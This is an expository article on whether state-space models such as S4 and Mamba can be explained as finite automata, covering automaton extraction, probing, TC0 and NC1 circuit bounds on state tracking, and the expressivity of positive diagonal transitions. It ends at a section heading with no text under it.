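# State-space models and linear recurrent networks as test cases for state-machine explanations

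## What a state-machine explanation claims, and why linear recurrent networks are a middle case

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, the best-known examples, are neural networks that process a sequence, such as the words of a text, from left to right while carrying a fixed-size block of numbers from each position to the next. State-space models belong to a wider family called linear recurrent networks, which researchers developed to use less computation than the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A linear recurrent network's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length.

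The numbers these networks carry forward are called the "state", which suggests a way to explain the networks. A state-machine explanation describes a network as a device that keeps a current state, updates it by a fixed rule at each input, and reads its answer from the updated state. The explanation is short, covers inputs of any length, and predicts behaviour on untested inputs. It best suits state tracking, which means working out the current state of a system after a sequence of updates, such as who holds which ball after many swaps.

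Classical recurrent networks, which pass every new state through a nonlinear function, fit a state-machine description well, and researchers have extracted working automata from them since the 1990s. Transformers fit it badly because they carry no state forward. State-space models resemble classical recurrent networks, but Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that the common versions share transformers' theoretical limits on state tracking. The word "state" in the name is therefore not evidence that a given network implements a state machine, which has to be established by proof and experiment.

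### Two small automata

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and input. An output rule assigns an answer to each state. In the simplest case the answer is "accept" or "reject", and the set of strings the automaton accepts is called a regular language.

Parity is one of the simplest interesting cases. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and the task is to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Merrill and colleagues picture it as a world with a single light switch, where a 1 flips the switch and a 0 leaves it alone.

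| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| off (even) | off | on |
| on (odd) | on | off |

The flip-flop, a one-bit memory cell, also has two states, but two of its inputs overwrite the state instead of modifying it.

| Current state | hold | write 0 | write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The flip-flop's state depends only on the latest write, so a device can find it by searching backwards for that write. Such a search doesn't work for parity, because changing any single symbol, however early, changes the answer.

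### What the explanation has to show

Take a network with internal state h and an automaton with states q and transition rule δ. A state-machine explanation has to establish three things.

1. Internal states correspond to automaton states. There is a map m that assigns an automaton state m(h) to every internal state the network reaches. Many internal states may map to the same automaton state.
2. The network's update matches the automaton's transitions. If the input x takes the network from h to h′, then m(h′) = δ(m(h), x).
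3. The output depends on that state. If an experimenter swaps an internal state that maps to "off" for one that maps to "on", the network's later answers change as the automaton's would.

Correct answers alone do not establish any of this, because a network can be right on every string up to some length using a shortcut, a solution that does not apply the automaton's update step by step.

The criteria also need a restriction on m. Suppose a network stores its whole input, and let m be the procedure "run the automaton on the stored string". The first two criteria then hold by construction, but we learn nothing about the network, because m does the tracking. A transformer would pass this way, since it keeps every earlier position available. For an explanation to be informative, m must be too simple to do the tracking itself, for instance "find the nearest of these four points" or "take a weighted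 sum and compare it with a threshold", and the same m must work for inputs of every length.

Some networks fall in between, such as one that keeps a running count of the 1s in its input. Mapping each count to "odd" or "even" gives the parity, and adding one to the count corresponds to flipping the parity machine's state. But the count grows without limit while the network's numbers have limited precision, so the network implements the parity machine only up to some input length.

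The substantive claim in a state-machine explanation is that a finite number of states is enough to describe the network. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines a sequential machine by a set of states, a transition function and an output function, which covers both automata and recurrent networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) notes that a recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings is already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states. The open question for any particular network is whether its states fall into a few groups that each behave as a single state.

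### Extracting automata from classical recurrent networks

The simplest classical recurrent network updates its state by h_t = tanh(U h_(t-1) + V x_t), where U and V are learned matrices and tanh squashes every entry to between −1 and 1. Much of the early extraction work used a "second-order" variant, h_t = g(W(x_t) h_(t-1)), in which the input symbol x_t selects the matrix W(x_t) and g is another squashing function.

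Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that the states a recurrent network visits tend to cluster, and hypothesized that the clusters are the states of an automaton the network has learned. Their procedure divides the range of each of the N state neurons into q equal intervals, which splits the space into q^N boxes. It starts from the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which box the network lands in. It then does the same from each new box until no more turn up. Each box the network enters becomes an automaton state, and each move between boxes becomes a transition. A standard algorithm then merges the redundant states.

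Omlin and Giles tested this on a randomly generated automaton with ten states. They trained 25 networks of eight neurons on 1,000 short strings, then tested them on random strings of length 1,000. The networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the smallest extracted automata that agreed with the training strings misclassified 0.02%. The extracted automata therefore describe the language better than they describe the networks. Omlin and Giles report that the networks' internal states become less stable as strings grow longer, and the automata leave out this drift.

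Later work mostly replaced the boxes with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number K of clusters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages over two symbols. The fifth, for example, accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each grammar, they trained ten networks from random initial states and ran the extraction with 13 values of K. They recovered a fully correct automaton in 75% of runs on average, ranging from 50% on the third grammar to 100% on the first. Many runs failed because K was smaller than the number of states the automaton needed.

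All of this rests on what Marzouk calls the clustering hypothesis, which says that training on a regular language sorts the hidden states into well-separated regions, one or more for each state of the smallest automaton for that language. Das and Mozer, in *Finite State Machine Induction*, adopted a strong form of it, in which the network's state is always one of a finite set of true states plus noise from inaccurate weights, and they built a network that removes the noise as it learns. The hypothesis also requires all the points in a region to move to the same region on the same input. When they do not, the usual remedy is to keep the most frequent transition and drop the others. The resulting automaton looks tidy whether the dropped transitions made up 1% of cases or 40%, so a tidy diagram by itself is weak evidence for the second criterion.

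Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, had raised a deeper objection. A recurrent network is a dynamical system, and in some such systems two nearly identical starting points soon end up far apart. Dividing the space of such a system into regions can produce what Kolen called "illusory finite state descriptions". Wang and colleagues answered with their experiments on random initial states, in which the extraction barely depended on where the networks started, given enough clusters. That seems a fair answer for networks trained to perfect test accuracy on a known regular language. It is much weaker for a network whose task has no known automaton, because nobody can check the extracted automaton against a correct one.

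Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a method that does not fix the clusters in advance. It relies on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher about whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The trained network serves as the teacher. Running the network on a string answers the first kind of query. To answer the second, the method keeps a coarse partition of the network's hidden states and compares the proposed automaton with the one this partition defines. When the two disagree on a string, the network's classification of that string determines which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives a counterexample. If the partition is too coarse, the method splits one of its regions in two.

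On networks with 100 hidden units per layer, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. Their method also exposed errors that testing had missed. One network had learned a simple format for email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it also accepted "25.net". They report that such cases were frequent. A network with near-perfect test accuracy can therefore still be computing something other than the proposed state machine. However, L* builds its automaton from the network's accept-or-reject outputs and uses the hidden states only to find counterexamples. A match therefore shows that the network and the automaton behave alike, but the first criterion needs separate evidence.

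Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, tied the automaton more closely to the hidden states. They start from a tree with one state for every prefix of a few hundred short strings. Each state is labelled with whether the network accepts that prefix and with the network's hidden vector after reading it. Two states merge if their accept/reject labels agree and their vectors point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.99 in the main experiments). Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings that were not in the tree. Built from 300 strings, the automaton was correct in every run for Tomita grammars 1 to 6 and in three of five runs for grammar 7, where k-means did little better than chance.

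They also found that it helps to keep training after the network has stopped making mistakes. The number of states left after merging tended to fall, as if training itself were merging redundant states. They tentatively attribute this to saturation. As weights grow, tanh pushes each entry of the state towards −1 or 1, and a vector whose entries can only be −1 or 1 has finitely many possible values. If that is right, the nonlinearity sorts states into clusters, and a linear recurrence has no nonlinearity between steps to do this. The section "Why a linear recurrence cannot correct errors in its tracked state" covers whether its states can stay in stable clusters at all.

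### The linear recurrence and its sum form

A layer of a linear recurrent network updates its state by

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t-1) + b(x_t).

The transition matrix A(x_t) multiplies the old state, and the input term b(x_t) adds new information. When A depends on the input, the model is the second-order network of the 1990s without the squashing function, but with an added input term.

A linear recurrent layer closely resembles a weighted automaton. As Marzouk defines it, a weighted automaton's state is a vector, each symbol multiplies that vector by a matrix, and the output is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Ordinary automata are a special case. For parity, let (1, 0) stand for "off" and (0, 1) for "on". The symbol 0 gets the identity matrix, and the symbol 1 gets the matrix that swaps the two entries. So linearity alone does not prevent a layer from being a state machine. Whether it can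 be one depends largely on which matrices the architecture allows. The swap matrix, for example, is not diagonal, so a layer limited to diagonal matrices could not use it.

Write A_t for A(x_t) and b_t for b(x_t), and start from h_0 = 0. Three steps give

h_1 = b_1

h_2 = A_2 b_1 + b_2

h_3 = A_3 A_2 b_1 + A_3 b_2 + b_3.

In general, h_t is the sum of A_t A_(t-1) … A_(j+1) b_j over all positions j up to t. Each input contributes one term, multiplied by every later transition matrix up to A_t. The order of the matrices matters because swapping them usually changes the product.

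The flip-flop, whose state is one number, is a good check. "Hold" has A = 1 and b = 0, "write 1" has A = 0 and b = 1, and "write 0" has A = 0 and b = 0. For the sequence write 1, hold, hold, the sum is 1·1·1 + 1·0 + 0 = 1. For write 1, hold, write 0, it is 0·1·1 + 0·0 + 0 = 0. The recurrence gives the same values one step at a time.

The sum form is what makes these networks fast to train. During training the whole sequence is available from the start, and within a layer neither A_t nor b_t depends on the state, so the layer can compute all of them at once. What remains is to combine them, and two consecutive steps collapse into one step of the same kind: applying (A_1, b_1) and then (A_2, b_2) is the same as applying (A_2 A_1, A_2 b_1 + b_2) once. A computer can therefore combine neighbouring pairs of steps simultaneously, then pairs of pairs, and so on, and get through 1,024 positions in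 something like ten rounds instead of 1,024. A tanh between the steps spoils this. The composition of two tanh updates is not another tanh update, and the computer has to go through the sequence in order. (The two forms agree exactly for real numbers; with the rounded numbers of actual hardware, as Merrill and colleagues note, they can differ slightly.)

Combining steps means multiplying matrices, which is expensive when they are large and unstructured. Practical architectures therefore restrict A.

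S4 learns one transition matrix, A, per layer and applies it at every position regardless of the input, so the input affects the state only through the additive term. Because A is constant, the weight on each input depends only on how long ago it came. The weighted sum of inputs is therefore a convolution, which computers can evaluate quickly.

Mamba lets the input change the transition. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) describes how the layer converts a continuous-time system into discrete steps with A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where the network computes the step size Δ_t from the current input. The learned matrix A is diagonal with negative entries, so each entry of the state shrinks by its own factor between 0 and 1. A small step size gives a factor near 1 and lets in little of the input, much like "hold"; a large one gives a factor near 0, so the input can replace most of the old state, much like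 a write. Mamba-2, a later version, restricts A further. *GHOST* (2026) describes this A as a single learned number times the identity matrix for each head, one of several units that work in parallel within a layer. All the entries of a head's state therefore shrink by the same factor.

DeltaNet's state is a matrix that works as an editable lookup table. At each position the layer computes a key vector k_t of length one, a value vector v_t and a strength β_t between 0 and 1. It multiplies the state by A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ and then adds β_t k_t v_tᵀ. When β_t = 1, the multiplication clears whatever the table held under that key, and the addition writes the new value in its place. Entries under perpendicular keys stay as they were. Because A_t is not diagonal, a single update can mix several entries of the state.

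In a transformer, by contrast, each layer's attention compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at all earlier positions and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. There is no update rule that turns the state at position t−1 into the state at position t. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes the contrast as one of capacity, since Mamba has to compress all past context into a fixed-size state, while attention can draw on the whole context.

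The sum form blurs this contrast. If the layer's output is y_t = C_t h_t, with C_t a readout matrix, and the additive term is B_j x_j, then the output is a weighted sum of all inputs so far, in which input j has the weight C_t A_t … A_(j+1) B_j. These weights can be laid out in a grid and read like an attention map, and *Sequential Token Merging* reports an earlier derivation that does this for Mamba. The same layer can therefore be described as updating a state or as looking back over all earlier positions. It differs formally from attention in the product A_t … A_(j+1), through which every input between j and t alters the weight by its own transition matrix. Linear recurrent networks are a middle case because both descriptions fit them, and the formula alone does not determine which is more useful for a particular trained network.

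### Two places to look, and what a probe can tell

A Mamba-style model might hold a tracked state in two places. One is the recurrent state h_t, which belongs to a single layer and passes from each position to the next. The other is the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. It passes up through the layers but stays at its position. Transformers have a residual stream but no recurrent state.

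The recurrent state and the residual stream can hold different information. According to the dimensions in *GHOST*, the state of one Mamba-2 head is a grid of P by N numbers, which the readout reduces to P numbers for the rest of the network. The recurrent state can therefore carry information that does not reach the residual stream at that position. Conversely, a layer's recurrent state might carry only a count of 1s, and later layers, which apply nonlinear functions, might compute from it whether the count is odd. The parity would then appear in the residual stream even though no recurrent state stores it explicitly.

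This matters for the second criterion because, in a model without attention, the residual stream at one position affects the next position only through a recurrent layer. The update that has to match the automaton's transitions therefore runs through the recurrent states. Finding the automaton's state in the residual stream shows that the network has computed it by that point, but not that the network carried it forward from the previous position. Having several layers complicates this, because the higher layers receive inputs that already depend on the past through the lower ones. Weiss and colleagues, whose networks had two layers, treated the state vectors of all the layers together as the state of the whole network, and the same convention works here.

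The standard tool for looking in either place is the linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many sequences, records the activations at one of these places, labels each with the automaton's true state at that moment, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new sequences, the state is decodable there. Keeping the probe linear applies the earlier restriction on m, which is needed because a powerful enough probe could run the automaton itself on a stored copy of the input.

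A probe can fail even when the state contains the information it is meant to find. For example, the count of 1s in a sequence determines its parity, but a linear classifier given only that count can only set a threshold. Since odd and even counts alternate, it does hardly better than guessing. Information can also be hard to recognize in the state's original coordinates. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines Mamba models trained to return the value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence. Their recurrent state has no evident structure when inspected directly, but projecting it onto the vocabulary gives a recognizable table of the key-value pairs.

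A positive result can mislead in the opposite direction, because the network may not use the information a probe decodes. It may compute a quantity as a by-product that nothing later depends on, or hold two copies and rely on the one the researcher did not probe. Even untrained networks mix recent inputs into their activations, so on short sequences a probe can sometimes reconstruct the state from traces of the input. Testing whether a network uses what a probe finds requires an intervention. Erasure removes directions from the activations until no linear probe can recover the state, and the researcher then measures whether the network's behaviour gets worse. For a more direct test of a recurrent state, a researcher can run a parity network on two strings, one that leaves the switch off and one that leaves it on, replace the first run's recurrent states with the second's, and continue with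 the same symbols. If the network implements the two-state machine, every later answer should flip.

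## What complexity proofs rule out for both Mamba-style models and transformers

A proof can rule out a state-machine explanation before anyone trains a network, by showing that no choice of weights makes the architecture implement the automaton at every input length. Merrill and colleagues proved that constant-depth circuits can compute anything S4 and Mamba compute, as Merrill and Sabharwal had shown for transformers in 2023. If a widely believed conjecture holds, following five objects through a long series of swaps needs deeper circuits, so no choice of weights lets any of these networks do it at every input length.

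### Constant depth and logarithmic depth

A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which determines how long the circuit takes if all gates on a level work at once. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the two classes discussed here, the number of gates can grow at most polynomially with n, and one simple procedure must generate the whole family.

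TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, and gates may take any number of inputs. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. For each k, a threshold gate tests whether the string has at least k 1s. Combining that gate with the negation of the gate for k+1 tests for exactly k, and an OR over the odd values of k gives the answer. Longer strings need more gates, but the circuit's depth stays the same.

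In NC1 circuits, each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow in proportion to log n. These circuits can simulate every finite automaton. The circuit represents each input symbol as a table that lists where each state goes, then combines neighbouring tables in pairs, just as the steps of a linear recurrence can be combined. After about log₂ n rounds, a single table describes the effect of the whole string.

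Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is larger, but nobody has proved it. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places the two classes at the bottom of a chain of inclusions that runs up to P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, and notes that whether these inclusions are strict is a long-standing open question.

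### Why five balls are hard to follow

A list of instructions for rearranging five balls in a row might be to swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. Working out where every ball ends up, for a list of any length, amounts to solving the word problem of S5, the group of all orderings of five objects. Swaps are enough because any reordering can be made from them. This problem is NC1-complete, which means it is in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. A TC0 solution to the S5 problem would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0.

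Barrington (1989), in *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC^1*, proved this for every non-solvable group. The proof builds logic gates from reorderings of the balls. Let γ move the balls round the positions 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let δ move them round 1→3→5→4→2→1. Applying γ, applying δ, undoing γ and then undoing δ moves the balls round 1→3→2→5→4→1. If we leave out both γ steps, the δ steps cancel and every ball returns to where it started. The same happens if we leave out both δ steps. Suppose we include the γ steps only when one true-or-false value is true, and the δ steps only when another is true. The balls then end up in new positions only if both values are true, so the sequence works as an AND gate.

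The result is again a cycle through all five positions, so the next gate can use it as an input. A NOT gate needs only one extra fixed reordering. Each level of gates makes the list of reorderings at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth c·log₂ n becomes a list of roughly n^(2c) reorderings, which is still polynomial in n.

In a commutative group, the order of the steps makes no difference, so the four steps always cancel and the trick fails at the first level. In a solvable group, which is built up in layers from commutative groups, the trick works for a fixed number of levels, after which every sequence cancels. In S5 and its subgroup A5, it works for any number of levels.

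Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in less artificial settings, including Python code that swaps entries of a list, stories in which people trade coins, and chess. Their chess example uses source-target notation, which gives only the squares a piece leaves and enters. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8, and encode each swap as twelve moves. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White shuffles a piece between a1 and b1. All six of Black's moves run along a rank or a file, so they are legal whichever of the five pieces stand on the two squares. A program that could compute the final board for every such game could also determine whether the first ball had returned to its place, which is already an NC1-complete problem.

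The notation matters a good deal, because standard chess notation names the piece that moves, which may make tracking easier. The reduction shows that some lists of moves are as hard as S5, but no chess player would produce these lists, and they ignore the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. The reduction therefore does not imply that ordinary games are hard to follow.

### The proof for S4 and Mamba

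The proof uses the sum form of the layer, whose terms are the products A_t … A_(j+1) b_j. For each pair of positions j and t, one part of the circuit multiplies the transition matrices between them and applies the result to b_j. There are about n²/2 pairs, a polynomial number, and the circuit can process them all in parallel. Threshold gates, which can add n numbers in constant depth, then sum the terms for each h_t.

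The other parts of the network, such as feed-forward layers, normalization and the formula for Mamba's step size, each deal with one position at a time, and constant-depth circuits can compute them to the required precision. A network with a fixed number of layers becomes a stack of a fixed number of such circuits. The remaining question is whether a constant-depth circuit can multiply up to n transition matrices, and the answer depends on the kind of matrix.

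S4 uses the same matrix A at every position, so each product is a power of A. Every 2 by 2 matrix satisfies an equation of the form A² = pA + qI, where p and q are numbers and I is the identity matrix. Then A³ = pA² + qA = (p² + q)A + pqI, and every higher power also reduces to a multiple of A plus a multiple of I. A d by d matrix satisfies a similar equation of degree d, so any power of it is a weighted sum of I, A, …, A^(d-1). Dividing one polynomial by another gives the weights, and that division is in TC0.

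Mamba's matrices change with the input but are diagonal, so a product of n such d × d matrices reduces to d separate products of n numbers. These products can also be computed in TC0. Intuitively, logarithms turn a product into a sum, and threshold circuits are good at sums. Merrill and colleagues extend the argument to matrices of the form W D_t W⁻¹, where D_t is diagonal and W is the same for every input. When these matrices are multiplied, each W⁻¹ cancels with the next W. Mixing the entries of the state by a fixed change of coordinates therefore doesn't take the model beyond TC0.

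Together, these steps prove that if TC0 and NC1 differ, no S4 or Mamba model with a fixed number of layers solves the S5 word problem at every length.

### Where the proof stops

The proof fails when the transition matrices depend on the input and have no special form. A swap of two of the five balls can be written as a 5 by 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column. If a TC0 circuit could multiply any n matrices of this size, it could therefore solve S5, and TC0 would equal NC1.

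A gap in an impossibility proof does not by itself show that a network can do more, but Merrill and colleagues prove this for a variant they call IDS4, for "input-dependent S4", which computes every entry of A_t from the current input. IDS4 implements an automaton in the same way as the earlier parity example, with one entry of h for each state and one matrix for each symbol. A special start symbol writes a 1 at the initial state, and after that the additive input term is zero. For a ball that starts in position 5, the start symbol sets h to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Swapping positions 1 and 3 leaves h unchanged, swapping 3 and 5 gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and swapping 4 and 2 again changes nothing, so the ball ends in position 3.

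One layer of this kind can simulate any finite automaton. With these hand-chosen weights, it also meets the criteria for a state-machine explanation at every input length, because the map m only has to find which entry is 1.

Another way around the limit is to put a nonlinear function between the steps, which turns the layer back into a classical recurrent network. Mamba applies its nonlinear functions to a layer's output, not between one state and the next, so they don't remove the limit. Unlike a classical recurrent network, IDS4 can still be trained in parallel with the pairwise method. Merrill and colleagues left open whether such a model would be practical at the scale of a language model, since full matrices require a lot of computation and long products of them can explode or vanish during training.

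In principle, a model can go beyond TC0 while giving up surprisingly little parallelism. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues show that circuits only slightly deeper than log n can simulate any linear recurrent network. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20, and the extra factor is about 3. Nonlinear recurrent networks probably need depth proportional to the square of log n, which is 256 to 400 at these lengths. Several architectures since 2024, such as DeltaNet, have adopted richer transition matrices that need less computation than IDS4's. The section "Which state machines each kind of linear recurrence can implement" covers them.

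### Depth against length in trained networks

If the theorem applies to what networks learn in practice, S4, Mamba and transformers should need more layers as sequences get longer. Merrill and colleagues tested this on three groups of 60 elements each, so that the groups would differ only in how their elements multiply.

| Group | Elements | Commutative | Solvable | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
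| Z60 | the numbers 0 to 59, added modulo 60 | yes | yes | in TC0 |
| A4 × Z5 | an even reordering of four objects, paired with a number modulo 5 | no | yes | in TC0 |
| A5 | the even reorderings of five objects | no | no | NC1-complete |

An even reordering takes an even number of swaps. Each group element had its own token, and the network had to give the running product at every position, which provides more guidance in training than a single answer at the end. For longer and longer sequences, the researchers recorded the fewest layers that reached over 90% accuracy on held-out data, counting a sequence as correct only if every position was right.

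A single layer was enough for the classical recurrent network and IDS4 on all three groups at every length tried. As predicted, S4, Mamba and the transformer needed more layers as the A5 sequences grew longer. They also needed more layers for longer A4 × Z5 sequences, which the theorem does not predict, because that word problem is in TC0.

This second result weakens the first as evidence for the theorem, because whatever makes the networks need extra depth on A4 × Z5 might also account for much of the growth in depth on A5. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the architectures may be unable to express a constant-depth solution, since each may cover only part of TC0, or that a solution may exist but training fails to find it.

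For transformers, later theory favours the second reading. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealized transformer, whose attention spreads evenly over the positions tied for the highest score, can solve the word problem of every solvable group at all lengths. The construction uses eight layers for each basic commutative component, so it uses 32 layers for A4 × Z5, which has four components (of sizes 2, 2, 3 and 5). A much shallower transformer may still have no solution to learn. The first reading looks more likely for Mamba, because its transition entries are all positive, which already limits it on simpler tasks such as parity.

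S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer on the two non-commutative groups, and often needed fewer. So the networks that carry a state had a practical advantage, even though the same bound applies to both kinds of network. The experiment does not show why. Each network was also tested only at the length it was trained on, so even the one-layer successes do not show that a network had learned an update rule that works on longer inputs.

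A network that can express computations outside TC0 may still need many layers to learn the A5 task. *Structured Linear CDEs* (2025) reran the A5 test with newer models, including DeltaProduct, which builds a richer transition matrix by multiplying several DeltaNet-style matrices together for each input. DeltaProduct still needed four layers to pass 90% accuracy on sequences of only 20 elements.

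### What the theorem assumes

The assumption people most often leave out is that TC0 and NC1 differ. *M²RNN* (2026), for instance, describes tasks such as tracking chess moves as "strictly outside" what transformers and diagonal state-space models can express. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the qualifier "under standard conjectures". The proof that these models are contained in TC0 needs no conjecture, but the conclusion that they cannot express S5 depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. It would be very surprising if they were the same, so I would not reject the conclusion for relying on this conjecture, but I would state the condition.

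The proof allows each number about log n bits of precision, more than real hardware offers at very great lengths, and it also holds for any fixed number of bits. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the bound for Mamba to a number of bits that grows polynomially with n. Rounding is a subtler problem, because the proof concerns the sum form and assumes that the step-by-step recurrence computes the same function, but rounding after every step is a nonlinear operation between states. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a version of DeltaNet that can tell strings of even length from strings of odd length only because its numbers are rounded. This hand-built network has a different kind of transition matrix and does not break the TC0 bound, but it shows that the two forms can compute different functions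 when numbers are rounded.

The theorem's most consequential assumption in practice is that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. An earlier claim that linear state-space models can simulate any recurrent network relied on unlimited depth, so it does not contradict the theorem. State tracking requires far less depth. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), transformers whose depth grows with log n can handle state-tracking problems in NC1. A fixed-depth network can therefore be correct up to some input length, and that length can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

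*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) works out such a limit for a harder problem, deciding whether a path connects two points of a graph. A transformer with d layers can solve it for graphs of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60. The paper derives a similar limit for regular languages. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find any that work as well. Still, Merrill and colleagues' theorem does not give a length at which a particular Mamba model must fail.

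The bound is also a worst-case result, so a network that gets even one sequence in a billion wrong has not solved the word problem. It covers only a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate states and reads them back performs more sequential steps than its layers provide, so the bound does not apply to the whole procedure.

A model's failure on a task also doesn't show that the complexity bound caused it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also tested four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on long lists of variable assignments. On tasks with swaps, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. But it fell just as far on tasks whose hardest operation was adding a number modulo some maximum, and those tasks are in TC0.

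### What "illusion" establishes

The "illusion" in the title "The Illusion of State in State-Space Models" refers to expressive power. Merrill and colleagues argue that the recurrent design of S4 and Mamba doesn't let them track hard cases, such as S5, that transformers can't. The theorem supports this claim for inputs of unlimited length.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, no linear probe on a Mamba model's recurrent state or residual stream, at any layer, can return the correct element of S5 at every position of every sequence. Constant-depth circuits can compute both the model's state and the probe, so such a probe would solve S5 within TC0. The same limit applies to a transformer's residual stream. For S5, then, a state-machine explanation of either architecture with a simple map m must fail at some sequence length.

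The theorem rules out almost nothing below that length. A trained Mamba model might update a representation of the five balls at each swap and lose accuracy slowly, or it might use a shortcut that never represents the intermediate arrangements. Both are compatible with the bound but would need quite different explanations. For easier automata, the word "illusion" can be wrong. For instance, the one-number layer that implements the flip-flop has diagonal transitions, and its recurrent state is exactly the flip-flop's state.

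Mamba-style models and transformers share TC0 as an upper bound, but TC0 is a large class, and each architecture may be able to compute a different part of it. *Olmo Hybrid* cites earlier work in which linear recurrent networks had an advantage over transformers on the star-free languages, a family of regular languages that includes flip-flop-like memory but excludes parity.

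## Which state machines each kind of linear recurrence can implement

Mamba cannot compute parity or count modulo 3 on long inputs, because its transition matrices are diagonal and have only positive entries. The bound in the previous section does not rule out either task, since both are in TC0. A layer can implement more automata if the architecture allows negative entries, complex entries, or matrices that mix the entries of the state.

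*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) defines a layer as implementing an automaton if some map from the layer's states to the automaton's states agrees with both update rules. This definition includes the first two criteria for a state-machine explanation but doesn't require the map to be simple. That makes the impossibility results stronger, because they rule out complicated maps too. In most of the constructions below, the map is simple anyway, because the layer visits a small set of points and the map only has to identify the nearest one.

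The results assume finite precision, with a number of bits that stays fixed however long the input is. This is stricter than the TC0 proof, which allowed about log n bits, and closer to real hardware. Most of the proofs also let a layer compute its output with any function, and its transition matrix and additive term with any function of the current input alone. The limits therefore come from the recurrence, and a better feed-forward layer would not remove them.

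### Positive diagonal transitions

Each entry of a Mamba layer's state has its own transition value between 0 and 1. With rounding, this value can be exactly 0 or 1, which is all the flip-flop layer from the first section needs. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, extend this to a layer that stores the latest symbol from any finite set. The layer writes the symbol in binary and leaves every entry unchanged when a symbol outside the set arrives.

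Other automata take several layers. Suppose the task is to accept 01, 0101, 010101 and so on. One layer can store the previous symbol. A second layer can write an error mark when the current symbol equals the previous one or when the string starts with 1. The network accepts if there is no error mark and the last symbol was 1. At each step, both layers either write a new value or keep the old one.

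By the time the second layer reads the first layer's state, the current symbol has already replaced the previous one. Sarrof and colleagues use entries that fade to recover the previous symbol. In a simplified version with one entry, the update is h_t = h_(t-1)/4 + x_t, where x_t is 0 or 1. The network can subtract x_t, which is its current input, leaving at least 1/4 if the previous symbol was 1 and less than 1/12 if it was 0. The two cases therefore stay distinguishable after rounding, whatever came earlier. If the entry faded by 1/2 at each step instead, a 0 after a long run of 1s would leave almost the same remainder as a 1 after a long run of 0s. Mamba can also recover the previous symbol with its short convolution over the last few positions.

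According to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, every finite automaton can be built by stacking simpler machines in a cascade, where each machine reads the input together with the states of the machines before it. The simpler machines are either memories, like the flip-flop, or groups. If a cascade needs only memories, the language it recognizes is star-free, meaning that an expression can describe it without the star, the operation "repeat any number of times". The alternating strings above are usually written (01)*, but they are star-free because they can also be described as the empty string plus all strings that start with 0, end with 1 and never contain 00 or 11. Sarrof and colleagues prove that networks with non-negative diagonal transitions can handle a regular language at every length if and only if it is star-free.

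Bracket matching with a limit on nesting depth is also star-free, and two layers are enough. The first layer computes the depth of each bracket by adding 1 for an opening bracket and subtracting 1 for a closing one. The second has a separate memory for each depth, which holds the latest bracket at that depth. After "( [ ]", the memory for depth 1 holds "(" and the memory for depth 2 holds "]". After "(" alone, the memory for depth 2 is empty. The automaton is in the same state both times, with one round bracket open, but the network's states differ. Reading the automaton's state from this network therefore requires ignoring the closing brackets left in memory.

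### Why positive transitions cannot track parity

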